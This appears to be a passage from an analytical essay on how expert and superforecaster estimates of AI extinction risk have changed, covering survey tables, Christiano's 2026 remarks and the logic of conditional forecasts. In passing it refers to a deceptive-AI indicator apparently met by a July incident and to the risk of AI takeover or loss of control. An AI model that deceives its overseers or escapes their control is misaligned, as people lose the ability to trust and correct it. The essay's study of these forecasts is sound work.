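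Another indicator from the 2023 debate was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. That hadn't happened by mid-2026, since the median for global catastrophe was 2.4% and extinction would almost always count as a global catastrophe.

The public series that McCaslin and colleagues opened on Metaculus, which runs until July 2100, could eventually offer a cleaner test. Besides the extinction question and the four indicators, it includes four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if an indicator happens and if it doesn't. If the power-seeking question resolves yes, anyone could compare the extinction forecasts from shortly before and shortly after, and check whether the forecast moved to the value given in the conditional forecast. The extinction forecast is 2%, from 76 people, which is a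 reasonable start, but the pairs would need many more forecasters than the indicators have attracted. It would also help if the same people answered both parts, since a change in who is forecasting can look like a change of mind.

### Researchers changed their dates but not their risk estimates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and compares them with a survey from the year before. *High-level machine intelligence* here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

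| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
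| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |

In about a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The risk estimates stayed the same or fell slightly.

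The wording of the questions explains much of the apparent inconsistency between the researchers' timelines and their extinction estimates. Neither of the extinction questions asked in both years has a deadline. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2047 instead of 2060 has no reason to change an estimate that covers all future time, unless they think an earlier arrival is more dangerous. In the last question in the table, respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so becoming surer of that shouldn't affect their answers either. Answers to a question about extinction by a fixed date would be more sensitive to timing. The survey first included such a question in 2023, about the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, but there are no earlier answers to compare them to.

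The 2022 sample was also small, with only 149 people answering the first extinction question. Their answers varied widely, so the true change in the mean could have been anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about four. The medians are probably also insensitive because people like round numbers, so a median of 5% can stay the same while many individual answers change. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the median has been at least 5% in every edition, and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave 5%. Some of them may have meant only that the risk is small but real.

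One noticeable change was that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Estimates of extremely good outcomes also became slightly less common, so researchers were moving away from extreme predictions more than they were becoming optimistic.

AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024, and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 edition for researchers' views. That paper put the first extinction question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, twice the researchers' median, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they learned from much of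 the same human writing.

### What changed for Paul Christiano

Since the July break-in, the clearest public statements have come from individuals. On 9 November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks many people might die in such a takeover, but that is not a forecast of extinction or a forecast for 2100.

Infobae reports that he was alarmed by AI systems' progress on a set of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Within a year, the share they could do acceptably rose from less than 2% to about 40%. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade, and called this a warning shot for many people. He is concerned that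 research on AI could speed up in the same way.

It is hard to tell how far his estimate of the risk moved. Infobae, citing the news site Gizmodo, reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he gave no new number, saying that any figure would only express a subjective opinion. His estimate of about 50% was for a world that built AI as fast and as easily as it could, so it can't be compared with the 15%. A 15% chance is already high for an outcome this bad, though an audience that hears "high risk" may think of a much larger number.

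He did give numbers for one step in the argument, the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress, which he put at about two-thirds in November, up from 50% two months earlier. If his 15% came entirely from futures with such an acceleration, the risk in those futures would be 30%, and raising their probability to two-thirds would bring the total to 20%. If some of the risk lay elsewhere, the rise would be smaller. So this change can account for an increase of at most five percentage points. Any further increase would have to come from a belief that acceleration itself had become more dangerous, or from other evidence such as the July incident.

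### Why an estimate might barely move

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith writes that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, and that steadily growing worry suggests an error in their reasoning. He makes an exception for a small risk that depends on something likely but not certain, such as AGI arriving by a given date, because people will probably learn that the danger is coming before they learn that they have survived it.

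An estimate that hardly changes after an alarming event can have quite different explanations. Here are three invented people who all put the risk of extinction at 2% before the event and 2.1% after it:

| | Chance they had given the event | Risk they had said they would give if it happened | Risk implied if it did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 95% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Ivan | 30% | 2.1% | 1.96% |
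| Julia | 30% | 5% | 0.71% |

Hana thought the event was very relevant, but she had expected it, so her 2% estimate already included nearly all of its effect. If it hadn't happened, her estimate would have fallen by a factor of twenty. Ivan was surprised by the event but thought it had almost nothing to do with extinction. Julia was surprised and had thought the event important, but she has moved only a thirtieth of the way to the estimate she said she would adopt.

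The 2023 ratings suggest that many people are like Ivan. Most of the relative risks were close to 1, so most respondents should hardly change their estimates if an indicator happens. On average, the experts gave deceptive AI a 66% chance and a relative risk of only 1.1, which makes them look like a mixture of Hana and Ivan. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some evidence of people like Hana. In the group it describes, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right, so those results gave them little reason to become more worried.

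Lack of surprise can't be the main explanation for the superforecasters, since AI repeatedly progressed faster than they forecast. They might think, like Ivan, that capability has little to do with danger, but in the panel's conditional forecasts, superforecasters roughly doubled their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if progress is rapid. A superforecaster who accepts that link between rapid progress and danger, and who now thinks rapid progress is more likely than before, should have become at least somewhat more worried.

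Nobody yet knows whether anyone is like Julia, because finding out requires a record of what people said beforehand and a new estimate from the same people afterwards. Even then, a shortfall could have innocent explanations. Julia might have imagined a more serious event than the one that met the criteria, or learned something reassuring at the same time, as some of the worried participants did in 2023 when governments reacted to GPT-4. She might also have decided on reflection that her 5% was a mistake. Carlsmith warns against sticking to an old view merely for consistency, which seems right here. But if many people abandon their conditional estimates when the event arrives, those estimates were a poor guide.

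McCaslin and colleagues suggested asking their participants again once the 2030 questions had resolved. Someone could do part of this now, because the deceptive-AI indicator has probably been met. A panel of judges would first decide whether the July incident met it. The eight superforecasters, and the five experts who rated that question, would then give a new estimate of extinction by 2100 without seeing their old answers. They would also say how closely the incident matched what they had pictured and list anything else that had changed their minds since 2023. Comparing the new estimates with the old conditional ones would distinguish forecasters like Julia from those like Ivan, and the probabilities they gave the event in 2023 would identify those like Hana.

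The panel could run a larger version by repeating its 2026 questions about catastrophe in 2027. Based on the experts' median answers, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise the overall risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Researchers could make the same calculation with each panellist's own answers. If a panellist now thinks rapid progress is much likelier but hasn't changed their risk estimate for each speed of progress or their overall estimate, their answers are inconsistent.

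Surveying the same people several times would reveal more than surveying them twice. If people use each piece of news fully when it arrives, an increase in one survey shouldn't make an increase in the next any more likely. If their estimates keep rising a little year after year, they have been reacting too slowly. Seven superforecasters gave new estimates only once, so their answers can't show such a pattern. The surveys of AI researchers can't either, because they draw a new sample each time.
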